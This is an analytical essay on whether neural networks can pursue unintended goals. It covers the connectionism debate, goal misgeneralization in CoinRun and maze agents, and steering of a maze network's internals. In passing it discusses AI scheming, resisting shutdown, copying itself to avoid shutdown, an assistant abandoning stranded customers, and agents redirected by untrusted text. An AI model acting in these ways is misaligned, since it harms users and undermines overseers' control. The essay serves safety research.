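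But "follows its instructions" can mean that a computer executes the steps of its program, or that it does what people asked. Every computer does the first. An airline's assistant executes its code correctly both when it rebooks a passenger and when it ends the conversation and leaves the passenger stranded. Only doing what people asked would rule out unintended ends, and correct execution doesn't guarantee that. Fortnow's point that goal-oriented behavior comes from training doesn't rule them out either, because training can produce behavior that nobody wanted.

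Fortnow also mentions Rice's theorem. For any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, the theorem rules out an algorithm that can inspect the code of every possible program and always decide correctly whether the program has that property. Fortnow is right that our inability to understand an algorithm is no evidence that it has agency or desires. But the same inability is also no evidence that a program will do what we intended. If the code doesn't generally reveal the output, then knowing that a program follows instructions tells us little about which outcomes it will steer toward.

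Neither side should rely too heavily on the theorem, because it concerns all programs at once and doesn't stop anyone from analyzing a particular one. Anyone can read B's five entries and see that it will miss a charger in cell 2, but a network with billions of weights has no short table to read.

One reader asked Fortnow whether human brains do something fundamentally different from computation, and argued that if they don't, computation can produce agents that at least strongly appear to have desires. Fortnow's conclusion is more modest than premise 2. He says he worries less about AI developing hostile agency of its own than about people misusing it or trusting it too much, which he considers serious but manageable risks.

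### The thermostat's loop

The psychologist Michael Tomasello (2025) gives a more specific requirement in *Agency and Intentionality*. He argues that some organisms evolved as feedback control systems because nature cannot prepare them for every contingency. They pursue goals, decide how best to do so in the current situation, and monitor whether their actions are working. In *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (2025), he suggests that AI research could benefit from studying how such agents evolved.

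You On AI's *Goal-Directed Agency*, an online summary of this work, applies the idea to language models by comparing them with a thermostat. A thermostat measures the room's temperature, compares it with a target, and turns the heating on or off to close the gap. A language model receives a prompt and produces a response, without a goal that it keeps checking against the world. On this account, the thermostat is closer to a biological agent than the language model is. This is the summary's wording, and Tomasello may put the point differently.

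Feedback is a much better requirement than storage, because a system without feedback, like program C, cannot correct its course. But feedback doesn't require a stored target, since B gets it by checking its cell before every move. If the thermostat account also requires a stored target, as the summary's phrase "goal state" suggests, then it requires something steering doesn't need.

Whether a language model gets feedback depends largely on how people use it. A model that answers one question and stops has little chance to see the effect of what it wrote. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* describes software frameworks such as AutoGPT and BabyAGI that break a goal into steps, give the model tools and have it evaluate its results. *Large Language Models for Control* (2025) tested language models as controllers of a physical greenhouse with sensors and actuators, comparing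 controllers that worked from a prompt alone with others that could also query a database or use predictions. All of them had a feedback loop like a thermostat's, with a language model in place of the switch. According to You On AI, Tomasello himself allows that future AI systems able to perceive and act in virtual environments might count as goal-directed agents.

A loop doesn't guarantee good control, though. *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction* (2026) reports tests on a simulated thermal system, with 30 randomized cases totaling 15,000 steps. Without extra training for the task, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B reached only 39.5% accuracy in the same feedback framework as the researchers' trained version. So Tomasello's requirement does matter, since the model in the loop also has to respond sensibly to what it observes. In both experiments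 people chose what to control, so neither is evidence that a language model pursues ends of another kind.

Biologists who ascribe goals to simple systems don't assume premise 2 either. *Mind Everywhere*, which defends talk of goals in biology, requires only persistence and plasticity for the lower forms of intelligence, so even groups of cells can count as goal-directed.

A system's architecture still matters. *Interrogating artificial agency* argues that to judge whether a system is an agent, we have to consider both its architecture and its behavior. The architecture can show which disturbances a system will probably handle. For example, anyone who reads B's table can predict that B will get stuck in cell 6. But the critic needs facts about the architecture that rule out every kind of unintended steering, and the absence of a goal module doesn't do that.

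### Goal reductionism and untried situations

Perhaps critics could avoid premise 2 by denying that goals are inner things at all. Belrose and Pope hold a view of this kind. They contrast goal realism, the view that goals are explanatorily fundamental and come before behavior, with goal reductionism, the view that talk of goals is a way of categorizing patterns of behavior. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* claims that an AI "simply learns a bunch of contextually-activated heuristics", which people may or may not find it useful to describe as a goal. On this view, even an AI that attributed goals to itself would do so after the fact.

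A reductionist cannot accept premise 2, that a system has no end unless some component stores it, because it treats ends as inner parts, which is a realist position. So a critic who cites Belrose and Pope for the view that goals merely summarize behavior cannot consistently argue that a network has no goals because it lacks a component that stores them.

In a footnote, Belrose and Pope add that goals "supervene on behavior". Supervenience is a philosopher's term for dependence of a certain kind: an agent's goal cannot change unless its behavior changes in some possible scenario. In symbols, if S is the set of all possible scenarios and π(s) is what the policy π does in scenario s, then the goal is some function f of the complete record of behavior:

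G(π) = f( { (s, π(s)) : s ∈ S } )

S includes scenarios nobody has tried. Training and testing cover only a subset, S_train. Two policies can agree on every scenario in S_train, disagree elsewhere, and so have different goals.

In the robot example, a scenario consists of the robot's cell and the charger's cell, so there are 25 scenarios. The builder tested only the five with the charger in cell 5. Program E is a table with an entry for each of the 25, and it always moves toward the charger. B and E make the same move in all five tested scenarios but different moves in 14 of the other 20. Neither has a goal module, and a reductionist can describe both completely in terms of behavior. But the builder wanted E, and B won't follow the charger when someone moves it. Whether a program is more like B or more like E is a question of fact, and adopting goal reductionism doesn't answer it.

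Belrose and Pope give a real case in which networks agree on the training data and differ elsewhere. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks with a loss function that rewarded bad performance on a separate set of examples. These "poisoned" networks were nearly perfect on the training data but did no better than chance on new examples. Ordinary training, on a task with two roughly equally likely answers, reached a network that was 98.5% accurate on new examples, although bad networks were close by. Belrose and Pope take this as evidence that training has a strong tendency toward networks that generalize well. It is good evidence for that, and it is a better reason for optimism than the lack of a goal module.

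How far the optimism extends depends on how different the new situations are. Belrose and Pope say that training needs to produce systems that behave the right way in all scenarios they are likely to encounter. That is a sensible practical standard, but someone has to check whether a given system meets it. They acknowledge major open questions about which behavioral patterns become more influential in situations unlike the training data, and how those patterns affect systems that run for a long time. Their boldest estimate, a probability of 0.1% or less, is for the spontaneous emergence of scheming, in which an AI deceives people about its aims while planning to gain power. They give no such figure for unintended ends in general, which require much less. In the robot example, B has an unintended end but deceives nobody and has no plan.

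Reductionism even predicts some unintended ends. Belrose and Pope hold that virtually all AIs learn to mimic some distribution of training data, and that if the data illustrate the pursuit of a goal, the trained system will behave as if it pursues something similar. If the human judges who rated the airline's assistant gave high marks to conversations that ended pleasantly, the data would illustrate the pursuit of pleasant endings, and a reductionist should expect the assistant to pursue them too.

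### Heuristics that pull in different directions

A more careful critic could argue that a network without a goal module is unlikely to steer consistently toward unintended ends, rather than that it cannot steer toward them at all. If the network is a bundle of local rules of thumb, some may push toward an outcome in a new situation while others push away from it, so its behavior may not consistently favor any outcome. This argument is much stronger than the original because it makes a prediction about behavior.

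An essay on the website Human Progress takes a similar view, arguing that AI systems need not develop a drive for self-preservation. It describes present agents as a "hot mess", often unpredictable and incoherent, and gives this as a reason not to allow them unrestricted access to email and bank accounts. An incoherent system can do harm without steering toward any harmful outcome.

But a messy bundle can still have a direction. Suppose that in some new situation each of a system's decisions either helps to bring about a certain outcome or works against it, and that each helps with probability p, independently of the others. If p = 0.5, there is no tendency either way. If p = 0.6, helpful decisions outnumber the others in 63% of runs of 10 decisions and in 97% of runs of 100, so a tendency that is barely visible in a short test can be almost certain to show over a long one. This is only drift,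 and a system that steers must also respond to obstacles. Still, occasional or even frequent lapses are not enough to show that a system has no overall direction.

The lean might also vary between situations. If p is 0.6 in half of them and 0.4 in the other half, the pushes cancel out on average, which is the case the careful critic needs. But a system that spends a whole week in a situation where p is 0.6 will still drift in one direction that week.

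To support this version, researchers would have to name the unwanted outcome in advance, place the system in many kinds of unfamiliar situations, and estimate how strongly it leans toward or away from the outcome in each, using long runs and putting obstacles in its way. If the system leaned toward the outcome in some kinds of situations and away from it in others, and gave up when blocked, the evidence would favor the critic. If the lean stayed the same, calling the system a bundle of heuristics would not be reassuring. The tests would also have to cover the whole system people deploy. In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner proposes using language models as components of larger architectures, where they might play a role similar to inner speech in humans and help the whole system become more flexible and agentic. A model that wanders when it runs alone might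 not wander with memory and planning components around it. But a commentary in The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, warns that engineers cannot simply combine modules for perception, planning and action and expect robust goal-directed behavior.

### Goals that people can see and change

The Quanta essay suggests another defensible claim, that people can read and replace a goal that comes from the prompt. The Human Progress essay likewise holds that the goals of properly designed AI systems are conditional and under outside control. It proposes giving a system goals of the form "Do X or optimize for Y only while you are running", always subject to further instructions, perhaps with a clause that sets the system's reward to zero if it resists shutdown.

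The proposal is attractive, but it would be much easier to carry out if the network had a goal module where engineers could write such a goal. Without one, they can put the condition in the prompt, though the network may not act on it in every situation, or they can penalize resistance during training, which directly covers only the situations that come up there. Someone who argues that networks have no stored goals therefore cannot assume that a network's goals are easy to edit.

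Human Progress also gives the example of a chess program, which never resists being switched off, even when it is about to deliver checkmate. That is true, but the program can only output chess moves, none of which could prevent a shutdown, so the example is weak evidence about an agent that can send email or run commands on a server. A more informative test would be to give a system actions that could prevent its shutdown and see whether it uses them.

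Researchers can test whether the prompt caused the copying by repeating an experiment like the one with the renewable energy chatbot without the sentences that set the goal. They can also substitute a different goal, or one that the shutdown would serve. If the copying stops when the goal sentences are removed, the prompt caused it, and the critic is right about that experiment. If some copying continues, something else is part of the cause.

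A result of zero needs careful reading. If an unwanted behavior never appears in n independent runs, the largest rate r that still fits the result at the usual 95% confidence level is given by

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n

Even after 300 clean runs, the true rate could be about 1%. At that rate, a system that handles a million similar tasks would show the behavior about 10,000 times. The calculation also applies only to situations like those in the test.

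The claim that people can see the goal also assumes that they wrote everything the model reads. An agent that works through an inbox or browses the web takes in text from strangers, and that text may affect what it does next. To show that users control such a system's goals, researchers would have to test whether it keeps to the user's request when other text conflicts with it, and whether changing the request changes the outcome. If the airline rewrote its prompt from rebooking flights to issuing refunds, and the assistant still cheerfully closed conversations with nothing resolved, then changing the prompt would not have removed the unintended end.

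## The earlier dispute over whether neural networks can have desires

Premise 2 of the critic's argument, that having an end requires a component that stores it and drives action, resembles an older claim in the philosophy of mind. Around 1990, philosophers argued over whether people could have beliefs and desires if their minds worked like neural networks, which they called connectionist models. Their dispute is probably the most careful examination the premise has had.

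### Alice's two reasons for going to the office

People ordinarily explain each other's behavior by citing beliefs and desires. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, treat this practice as a theory, usually called folk psychology. On their reading, the theory takes beliefs and desires to be "functionally discrete, semantically interpretable, states that play a causal role" in producing behavior and other mental states. They call these claims propositional modularity.

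"Functionally discrete" means that a person can gain or lose such states one at a time. For example, Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. "Semantically interpretable" means that each state has a content, such as that the keys are in the refrigerator, and that people can use the content to predict what Henry will do.

The example most relevant to goals is about Alice, who had two reasons to go to her office. She wanted to send some email, and she wanted to talk to her research assistant, whom she expected to find there. People readily accept that only the second desire made her go, even though the first might have been enough on another day. So the two desires must be separate states, one active and the other idle. Such a desire is a lot like the contents of a goal module, since it is distinct, it drives action, and Alice could lose it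 and keep her other abilities.

### A network trained on sixteen sentences

Ramsey and colleagues then built a network in which they could find no such states. It had 16 input units, four hidden units in the middle and one output unit. Each input was a sentence written as 16 zeros and ones, with the first eight standing for the animal and the last eight for the feature. "Dogs have fur", for example, was 11000011 00001111. In a standard network of this type, the hidden units h and the output y are

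h_j = σ(b_j + Σ_i w_ij x_i)

y = σ(c + Σ_j v_j h_j)

where x is the input, w and v are connection weights, b and c are constants called biases, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the whole network consists of 73 adjustable numbers.

The researchers trained the network until its output was consistently above 0.9 for ten true sentences and below 0.1 for six false ones, such as "Fish have fleas". It also correctly answered yes to "Cats have legs" and no to "Cats have scales", two sentences left out of the training.

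The network holds the information that dogs have fur, but no part of it holds that information alone. Every input code begins with 11, so the first two input units are on for every sentence, and changing a weight from either unit affects the calculation for all sixteen. Deleting a single weight would not remove "Dogs have fur" and leave the rest alone. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network used its belief about dogs' fur to answer some other question. But people assume that such questions about Alice or Henry generally have answers.

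They also trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from the first network's in many places, and no part of the difference corresponded to the added sentence. Training the second network separately, instead of training the first one further on the added sentence, weakens the comparison because separate training runs usually start from different random weights. Two networks trained on the same sixteen sentences might have differed just as widely.

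Ramsey and colleagues argue that if networks like theirs turn out to be the right account of human belief at the level of psychology, and not just of the brain's wiring, then beliefs and desires do not exist, just as phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, does not exist. They say it is too early to tell whether they are. They also expect some readers to conclude instead that, since people obviously have beliefs, the networks must be poor models of people.

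The argument is awkward for a critic of AI risk who wants to say that people have desires and neural networks don't. If brains also spread information over shared connections, the argument implies that people don't have desires either. The critic must therefore also claim that brains keep desires in discrete states. Byrnes's hardwired steering subsystem doesn't support this claim, because sending out reward signals is different from storing a particular desire, such as Alice's wish to send email.

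### Looking for the discrete states

Several readers suggested that the network does have separate beliefs. Similarly, a word processor may scatter a sentence over many memory addresses, but someone who knew the addresses could erase only that sentence. Ramsey and colleagues concede that such a hidden code would seriously undermine their argument, but they think critics have to show that one is likely.

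Others proposed that the belief is the pattern of activity in the hidden units, which for "Dogs have fur" was (21, 75, 73, 12). But the pattern exists only while the network processes the sentence, whereas people go on believing that kangaroos are marsupials while they think about something else. So perhaps the belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues answer that the network's dispositions all rest on the same weights, so it makes no sense to call one active and another idle.

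In *Beyond Eliminativism*, the philosopher Andy Clark argues that a good high-level description can group together mechanisms that are physically quite different, so talk of beliefs may be useful in this way even if it doesn't pick out discrete processing states. In the corridor programs, for example, "heads for cell 5" is true of both A and B and predicts what both will do, although one stores a number and the other a table.

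Clark also proposes identifying which belief caused an action by asking what would have happened without that belief. If someone sees a car crash and calls 999, their belief that there was a crash caused the call, because they would not have called without it. Their belief that cats have fur did not cause it, because they would have called anyway.

In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich objects to Clark's test with a detective story. A butler claims to have spent the evening at the village hotel and returned on the morning train. Inspector Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, and he infers that the butler is lying. Suppose he based this inference only on his belief about the train. Without that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and drawn the same conclusion, so Clark's test would wrongly imply that the belief about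 the train did not cause his inference.

This is a good objection to Clark's test as a definition of causation, and a practical warning for anyone who tests AI systems. Suppose the airline's assistant closes conversations cheerfully both because that earned high ratings and because it tends to keep exchanges short. If engineers train away one tendency and the assistant behaves as before, they can't conclude that the tendency played no part, because the other may have been enough by itself.

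### What ordinary talk of desires requires

In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* (1995), Frances Egan accepts more of the original argument than Clark does. She agrees that people treat beliefs and desires as inner causes of behavior, and she grants something like propositional modularity. But she denies that folk psychology includes any view of how the brain or a computer realizes these states.

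Egan argues that Ramsey and colleagues move too quickly from the claim that no discrete part of the network represents a proposition to the claim that the representation of that proposition causes nothing. This inference works only if every cause cited at one level of description must also appear as a discrete item at the level below. Egan denies this, using the gene for sickle-cell anemia as an example of a cause that may have no special place in biochemical theory. The example isn't ideal, since biochemists can point to the altered letter of DNA. A traffic jam would be a better example because it makes people late, though traffic jams aren't part of any theory of how engines work.

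Her evidence about folk psychology is more persuasive. Children have the concepts of belief and desire by age six or seven, and nothing suggests that they have opinions about the architecture of the mind. Adults largely agree about what other people want, although most have no idea what desires are made of. It would be strange if all their ordinary statements about desires were false because of how desires are stored, when they had never taken a position on that.

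Egan does set a limit, using the example of a robot that behaves exactly like a person because Martian scientists work its limbs and speech organs by remote control. The robot has no beliefs or desires of its own, since its behavior comes from the scientists' beliefs and desires. She similarly notes that a court would not regard a person who kills under hypnosis as having acted intentionally.

The hypnosis case may be the best model for critics who say that a prompted chatbot has only its user's goals. But those critics tend to conflate questions of blame and harm, which the case separates. Whether the killing expressed the hypnotized person's own desire matters for blame, but it doesn't change the harm to the victim. A prompted network is also less passive than the Martians' robot, because nobody controls each of its outputs from outside.

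Even Stich soon gave up the last step of the original argument, from folk psychology being wrong about beliefs to beliefs not existing. He argues that this step needs a theory of what makes a word refer to something. If a word refers only to things that fit nearly everything a theory says about them, a few mistakes in the theory are enough to rule out the existence of almost anything. But if a word can still refer to something that the theory describes very wrongly, as the philosopher William Lycan holds, it is hard to see why "phlogiston" didn't refer to oxygen. Stich suspects that when a theory is seriously wrong, there is often no definite answer to whether its terms refer to anything. If he is right, arguing over whether a network "really" has desires may not be productive, though there would still be a definite answer to which outcomes it reaches.

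### The queen that comes out early

*On Being Inexplicit* (Chandler 2000) recounts an earlier example from Daniel Dennett against the view that desires must be stored. A programmer said of a chess program that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The description fits how the program plays, but no part of the program represents getting the queen out early.

Chandler also reports a mechanism that the philosopher Robert Cummins suggested. Suppose the program prefers to move its less valuable pieces first, and also prefers aggressive moves. Aggressive moves are hard to make with minor pieces at the start of a game, so the queen tends to come out early, though neither preference is for an early queen.

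Jerry Fodor was the leading defender of the opposing view, which Dennett (1988) sums up as the claim that beliefs and desires are "real, causally involved, determinately contentful states". Fodor thought that having a belief or desire means having a sentence in an inner code, and that the sentence's computational role determines which it is. Philosophers often speak of sentences in a "belief box" or a "desire box", but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, the boxes are a metaphor for whatever computational role the sentences play. So even Fodor's theory needs explicit representations of desires but no separate place for them.

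Fodor answered the chess example by distinguishing core cases from derivative ones. People used to call many liquids water, but the impure ones count as water only because they contain H2O, which is what quenches thirst. Similarly, talk of desires explains behavior in the core cases, where an inner representation causes it, and other uses of the word are loose. On Chandler's account, Fodor treats the queen habit as procedural knowledge, a matter of how the program plays. He also points out that without some such requirement for an inner representation, the planets would believe Kepler's laws, since they follow them.

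The planets are a fair challenge to anyone who infers desires from regular behavior, but a test for steering excludes them, because a planet knocked out of its orbit takes up a new one instead of returning to the old. The same test suggests that Fodor was partly right about the queen. If the program works as Cummins suggests, and the opening happens to offer strong attacking moves with a knight, it will probably play those and leave the queen where it is. It wouldn't work around obstacles to bring the queen out, so an early queen looks more like a side effect than a goal. The program does steer toward winning, and it might have done so without representing that goal either, as the chess networks that play without search show.

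Chandler would call the habit a tacit desire because he assumes that the program's design gave its behavior the function of bringing the queen out early. His account therefore fits unintended goals poorly. If the programmer never meant the queen to come out early, and nothing selected for it, the habit has no such function and does not count as a desire under Chandler's definition, however persistently the program pursues that goal.

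### The frog and the black dots

Some philosophers hoped that evolution could settle what an inner state is about. When a small dark thing moves past a frog, a detector fires and the frog snaps at it. Since this fed the frog's ancestors, perhaps the detector's signal means "fly". *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science* (Dennett, 1991) quotes Fodor's objection that the detector could equally well be said to respond to "little ambient black things". Where the little black things in a pond are flies, frogs with either aim eat equally well, so "Darwin doesn't care" which description people choose.

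Fodor thought there had to be a right answer about what a state means, and looked for it in causes instead of evolution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* dates his asymmetric dependency theory to 1987 and a refined version to 1990. Roughly, a state means "fly" if other things trigger it only because flies do, and not the other way round. In a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Egan says that neither information-based theories nor those based on biological function pick out contents as fine-grained as people assume thoughts have.

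Dennett argues that considerations of resource use and efficiency rule out many silly descriptions of the frog, but that no hidden fact makes one of the remaining descriptions correct. Belrose and Pope use the same frog example to argue against goal realism.

An experiment can help show whether the frog is after flies or any dark dot if its eyes can tell the two apart, but it may not if they can't. The measure from MacDermott and colleagues illustrates this. Suppose a frog snaps at every dark dot, and an analyst compares two utility functions, one that gives 1 for snapping at a fly and one that gives 1 for snapping at any dot. In a pond with only flies, both score ln 2, about 0.69 nats. If half the dots are pellets, and the frog's eyes can tell pellets from flies, "any dot" still scores 0.69 but "fly" scores only 0.35, because it gives no reason to snap at a pellet. The experiment then favors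 "any dot". If the frog's eyes can't tell them apart, both score 0.69 again, and the frog may be after flies and making mistakes, or after dots and succeeding.

Predicting what a system will do in its current environment doesn't require answering the second question, but the answer matters more to someone planning a repair. For example, an assistant that sees only its conversations may not be able to tell a satisfied customer from one who politely gives up. Engineers could show it the booking records and check whether it keeps working until the flight is confirmed. If it does, the problem was missing information, which is much easier to fix than a tendency to end the conversation even when the assistant can see that the customer is stranded.

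### Goals without representations, and wanting without logic

The philosopher Michael Trestman later offered a more useful vocabulary for these disputes. He distinguishes explicit goal-directedness, which involves a representation of the goal state, from implicit goal-directedness, which is purely a matter of causes and dynamics. He separates both from evolutionary function. Program A is explicitly goal-directed and B only implicitly, while the frog's detector may have the function of catching flies regardless of what the frog represents. Separating goal-directedness from function also repairs Chandler's account, because a system can steer toward an outcome that it has no function of producing. Trestman's distinctions do not support the critic, however, because a network with no representation of a goal could still be implicitly goal-directed.

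Daniel McShea, who worked with Lee on the measures of persistence and plasticity, takes a position closer to the critic's in *Machine wanting* (2013). He argues that wants and preferences are physical things, not propositions, so no chain of pure logic can end in a want. A machine that ran on logic alone would therefore never want anything or be goal-directed. He proposes that all goal-directed systems have a nested structure, in which a small entity moves within a larger field that directs it but leaves it some independence, so it can stray and return. A bacterium in a chemical gradient fits this description.

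If McShea is right, adding a stored goal to a logic machine would not make it want anything, so his view does not support premise 2. His own requirement is also hard to use to argue that computers can't have wants, because a computer running a program is a physical process, even if what it computes is logic. McShea allows that the field could in principle be virtual, so ordinary computers might be able to simulate behavior driven by wants. He suspects, though, that goal direction works better with physical containment and may need new hardware. This is a conjecture about how well such systems would work, and a critic would need a reason to think they couldn't work at all.

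### From beliefs to goals

Ramsey and colleagues say their argument about beliefs extends straightforwardly to all other attitudes, including desires. As an argument about folk psychology, it probably does, since Alice's two desires are as separate as Clouseau's two beliefs. Egan's reply extends to desires just as easily. If people can attribute desires without any view about how they are stored, the lack of a storage place doesn't show that a system has no desires.

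The experiment extends less well to desires. The network only judged sentences, so it had no outcome to steer toward and no opportunity to recover from a setback. The experiment showed that many pieces of information can share the same few weights, but a system may have far fewer goals than beliefs. Program B has only one goal and no other to distinguish it from, so the puzzle about Alice doesn't arise. A chat assistant that takes on many tasks is more like Alice, and finding out which of its tendencies produced a given reply could be just as hard.

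Ramsey and colleagues denied that dispositions are beliefs because a belief must be able to stay inactive while another belief causes the behavior. But steering toward an outcome is itself a disposition, and it doesn't require separate states that can be active at different times. So even if the networks had shown that nobody has beliefs or desires, a system without them could still have steered toward an outcome.

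## Evidence from trained networks

Networks that play games or navigate mazes have outcomes to steer toward, unlike the network that Ramsey and colleagues trained. Researchers have tested several of these game-playing and maze-navigating networks in situations that their training did not include. Nobody designed a goal module into any of them.

### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin, which by default is always at the far right. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network on 100,000 such levels, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. They then moved the coin to a random reachable spot. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to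 the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. An agent that has lost its skills can cause accidents, but a skilled agent with the wrong aim can do far more damage because its skills help it reach bad outcomes.

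When the agent runs to the end of the level, it may be heading for the wall where the coin used to be, or simply going as far right as it can. To find out, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it, so its behavior is better described as going right than as heading for the wall.

The network also has a part that looks a little like a goal module. During training, a component called the critic estimates how much reward the agent can expect from each situation, and the training algorithm uses those estimates to improve the actor, which picks the moves. The critic's estimates were highest at the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. If the critic represented the agent's goal, the agent should have stopped at the wall, but it did not do so in any of the 114 cases.

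To separate goal misgeneralization from capability failure more formally, Langosco and colleagues start from the agent's path τ. They calculate p_agt(τ), the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing a goal, averaged over many possible goals. They also calculate p_dev(τ), its probability if the agent is following a fixed table of reactions, averaged over many possible tables. If both explanations start out equally likely, then

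P(goal-seeking | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ))

In a 20-by-20 grid, paths to the goal's former location scored 0.9999, while random paths scored 0.07. The researchers generated these paths by rule, so the test checks the definition but provides no evidence about trained networks. The calculation also quickly becomes impractical as environments grow.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude program that only moves or jumps to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often in the way. Armstrong and colleagues think the small difference probably comes from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, and they show it jumping endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Langosco and colleagues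 instead compared their trained agent with one that could not see the coin. The trained agent missed the coin less often, so the coin may have slightly attracted it.

Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the coin placed at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of the levels greatly improved the agents' behavior when the coin was not in its usual place, and doing it in more levels helped further. Rohin Shah and colleagues replicated the original failure in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them wherever they were.

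If an agent that only runs right misses the coin in half of the 2% of levels that were changed, it misses 1% of all the coins in training. It is a little surprising that the pressure from that 1% was apparently enough to produce a noticeably different policy.

### What the two sides make of the coin

This result is striking to people who worry about AI because the reward was correct. The agent was rewarded only for getting the coin, yet training produced an agent that hardly wanted it, if "wanted" is the right word. Langosco and colleagues argue that complex tasks are full of proxies, which correlate with the reward in training and are easier to learn than the real objective. They compare this with evolution, which selected people for the number of their descendants but produced people who care more about food and love than about having many descendants.

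Some people argue for AI risk by counting policies. A great many policies would do well in training, but only a few of them would do what the builders want elsewhere, so training will probably produce one of the others. Optimists cite the CoinRun result in reply. A great many strange policies would also fit the 2% of levels that were changed, about 2,000, without seeking coins in general, yet training found something close to coin-seeking. Those who make the counting argument respond that they never treated all policies as equally likely, and that most policies are still unwanted after simple ones get more weight. That response depends on the weights, and the CoinRun result is some evidence against a pessimistic estimate, at least for an objective as simple as getting a coin.

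The repair took little effort, as the optimists say, but the people who made it already knew what to vary. CoinRun's makers built the game to measure how well agents generalize, yet by default they put every coin in the same place. A similar regularity in a chat assistant's training would be harder to notice.

More variety in training doesn't always help as quickly. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese placed at random within a region in the upper right corner of a maze. They made the region larger for some agents, and the agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. In a third experiment, an agent earned a reward for opening chests and needed a key for each one. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers tested it on levels with twice as many keys as chests,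 the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, at the corner of the screen.

Armstrong and colleagues tried a fix that doesn't require knowing in advance what to vary. Their algorithm compared images from the training levels with images from 50 new levels, for which it had no reward information, and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. To select one, a person only had to choose between two pictures. An agent then trained on the chosen function got the coin in 71.70% of levels. This is a clear improvement, but the word "solving" in the paper's title overstates it, and the algorithm is proprietary, which makes it difficult for outsiders to check. The method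 temporarily makes the goal explicit by representing the candidates as separate functions, which a person can compare before training builds the chosen one into the weights.

The CoinRun result is good evidence against the claim that a network without a goal module can't pursue unintended ends, but it doesn't support the inference that the network must have a stored goal. Langosco and colleagues say their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization, in which a network learns an internal process that optimizes for an objective of its own. A learned habit of going right and avoiding monsters would account for all the behavior they observed.

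### The maze network and its cheese channels

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the inside of one of the maze networks, which has 3.5 million weights. Langosco and colleagues had trained it with the cheese always in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues put the cheese elsewhere and collected about 5,000 mazes with a fork, where one path leads to the cheese and the other to the top-right corner. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, and in the rest it went to the corner or reached neither.

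The network's path is partly predictable. A statistical model that used three distances in the maze predicted whether the network would get the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, against 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The network was more likely to get cheese that was closer to the fork in a straight line, even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps between them. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues.

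Halfway through the network, its activity at each step consists of 32,768 numbers in 128 grids called channels. The researchers looked at pictures of the channels and found 11 whose high values mark the position of the cheese. They then replaced the activity in those 11 channels with activity from a different maze and checked whether the most likely move at the fork changed. Over 200 mazes, it changed in 40% of cases when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the choice mostly, but not entirely, through the position of the cheese.

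The most impressive experiment changed a single number. The researchers set one value in one channel to +5.5 and left the other 32,767 alone, and the network often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. It didn't always work, and squares far from the route to the top right corner were harder to target. To measure the effect, Mini and colleagues calculated the probability that the network walks straight to the target square, and adjusted it for the length of the path:

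P_norm = (p_1 · p_2 · … · p_n)^(1/n)

where p_i is the probability of the correct move at step i. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These figures are per step. On a ten-step path, 0.647 means only a 1.3% chance of walking straight there without a single wrong move. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers did not find.

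The researchers also recorded the network's activity with and without cheese in the maze and took the difference. Subtracting this difference from the network's activity made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar difference for the corner strengthened the pull toward the corner when added, but did not weaken it when subtracted. If the network had a goal slot, the same method could presumably either strengthen or weaken a goal.

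The cheese channels only partly meet the three conditions for a goal module. They have a known location, but other parts of the network also do their job. The network uses them to choose moves. People can change them without destroying the network's ability to walk through mazes, but the change only partly redirects it. Mini and colleagues describe the network's goals as "redundant, distributed, and retargetable", which seems fair, though the retargeting is partial.

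The channels hold the position of the cheese, and nothing suggests that they also hold the network's tendency to go to it. Mini and colleagues report that subtracting the cheese difference often has the same effect as preventing the network from seeing the cheese, so the edits may work by giving the network false information about the maze. If so, they may be enough for an engineer who only wants the network to go somewhere else, but not for someone who hopes to remove an unwanted aim, because the network would still tend to go to cheese once the false information stopped.

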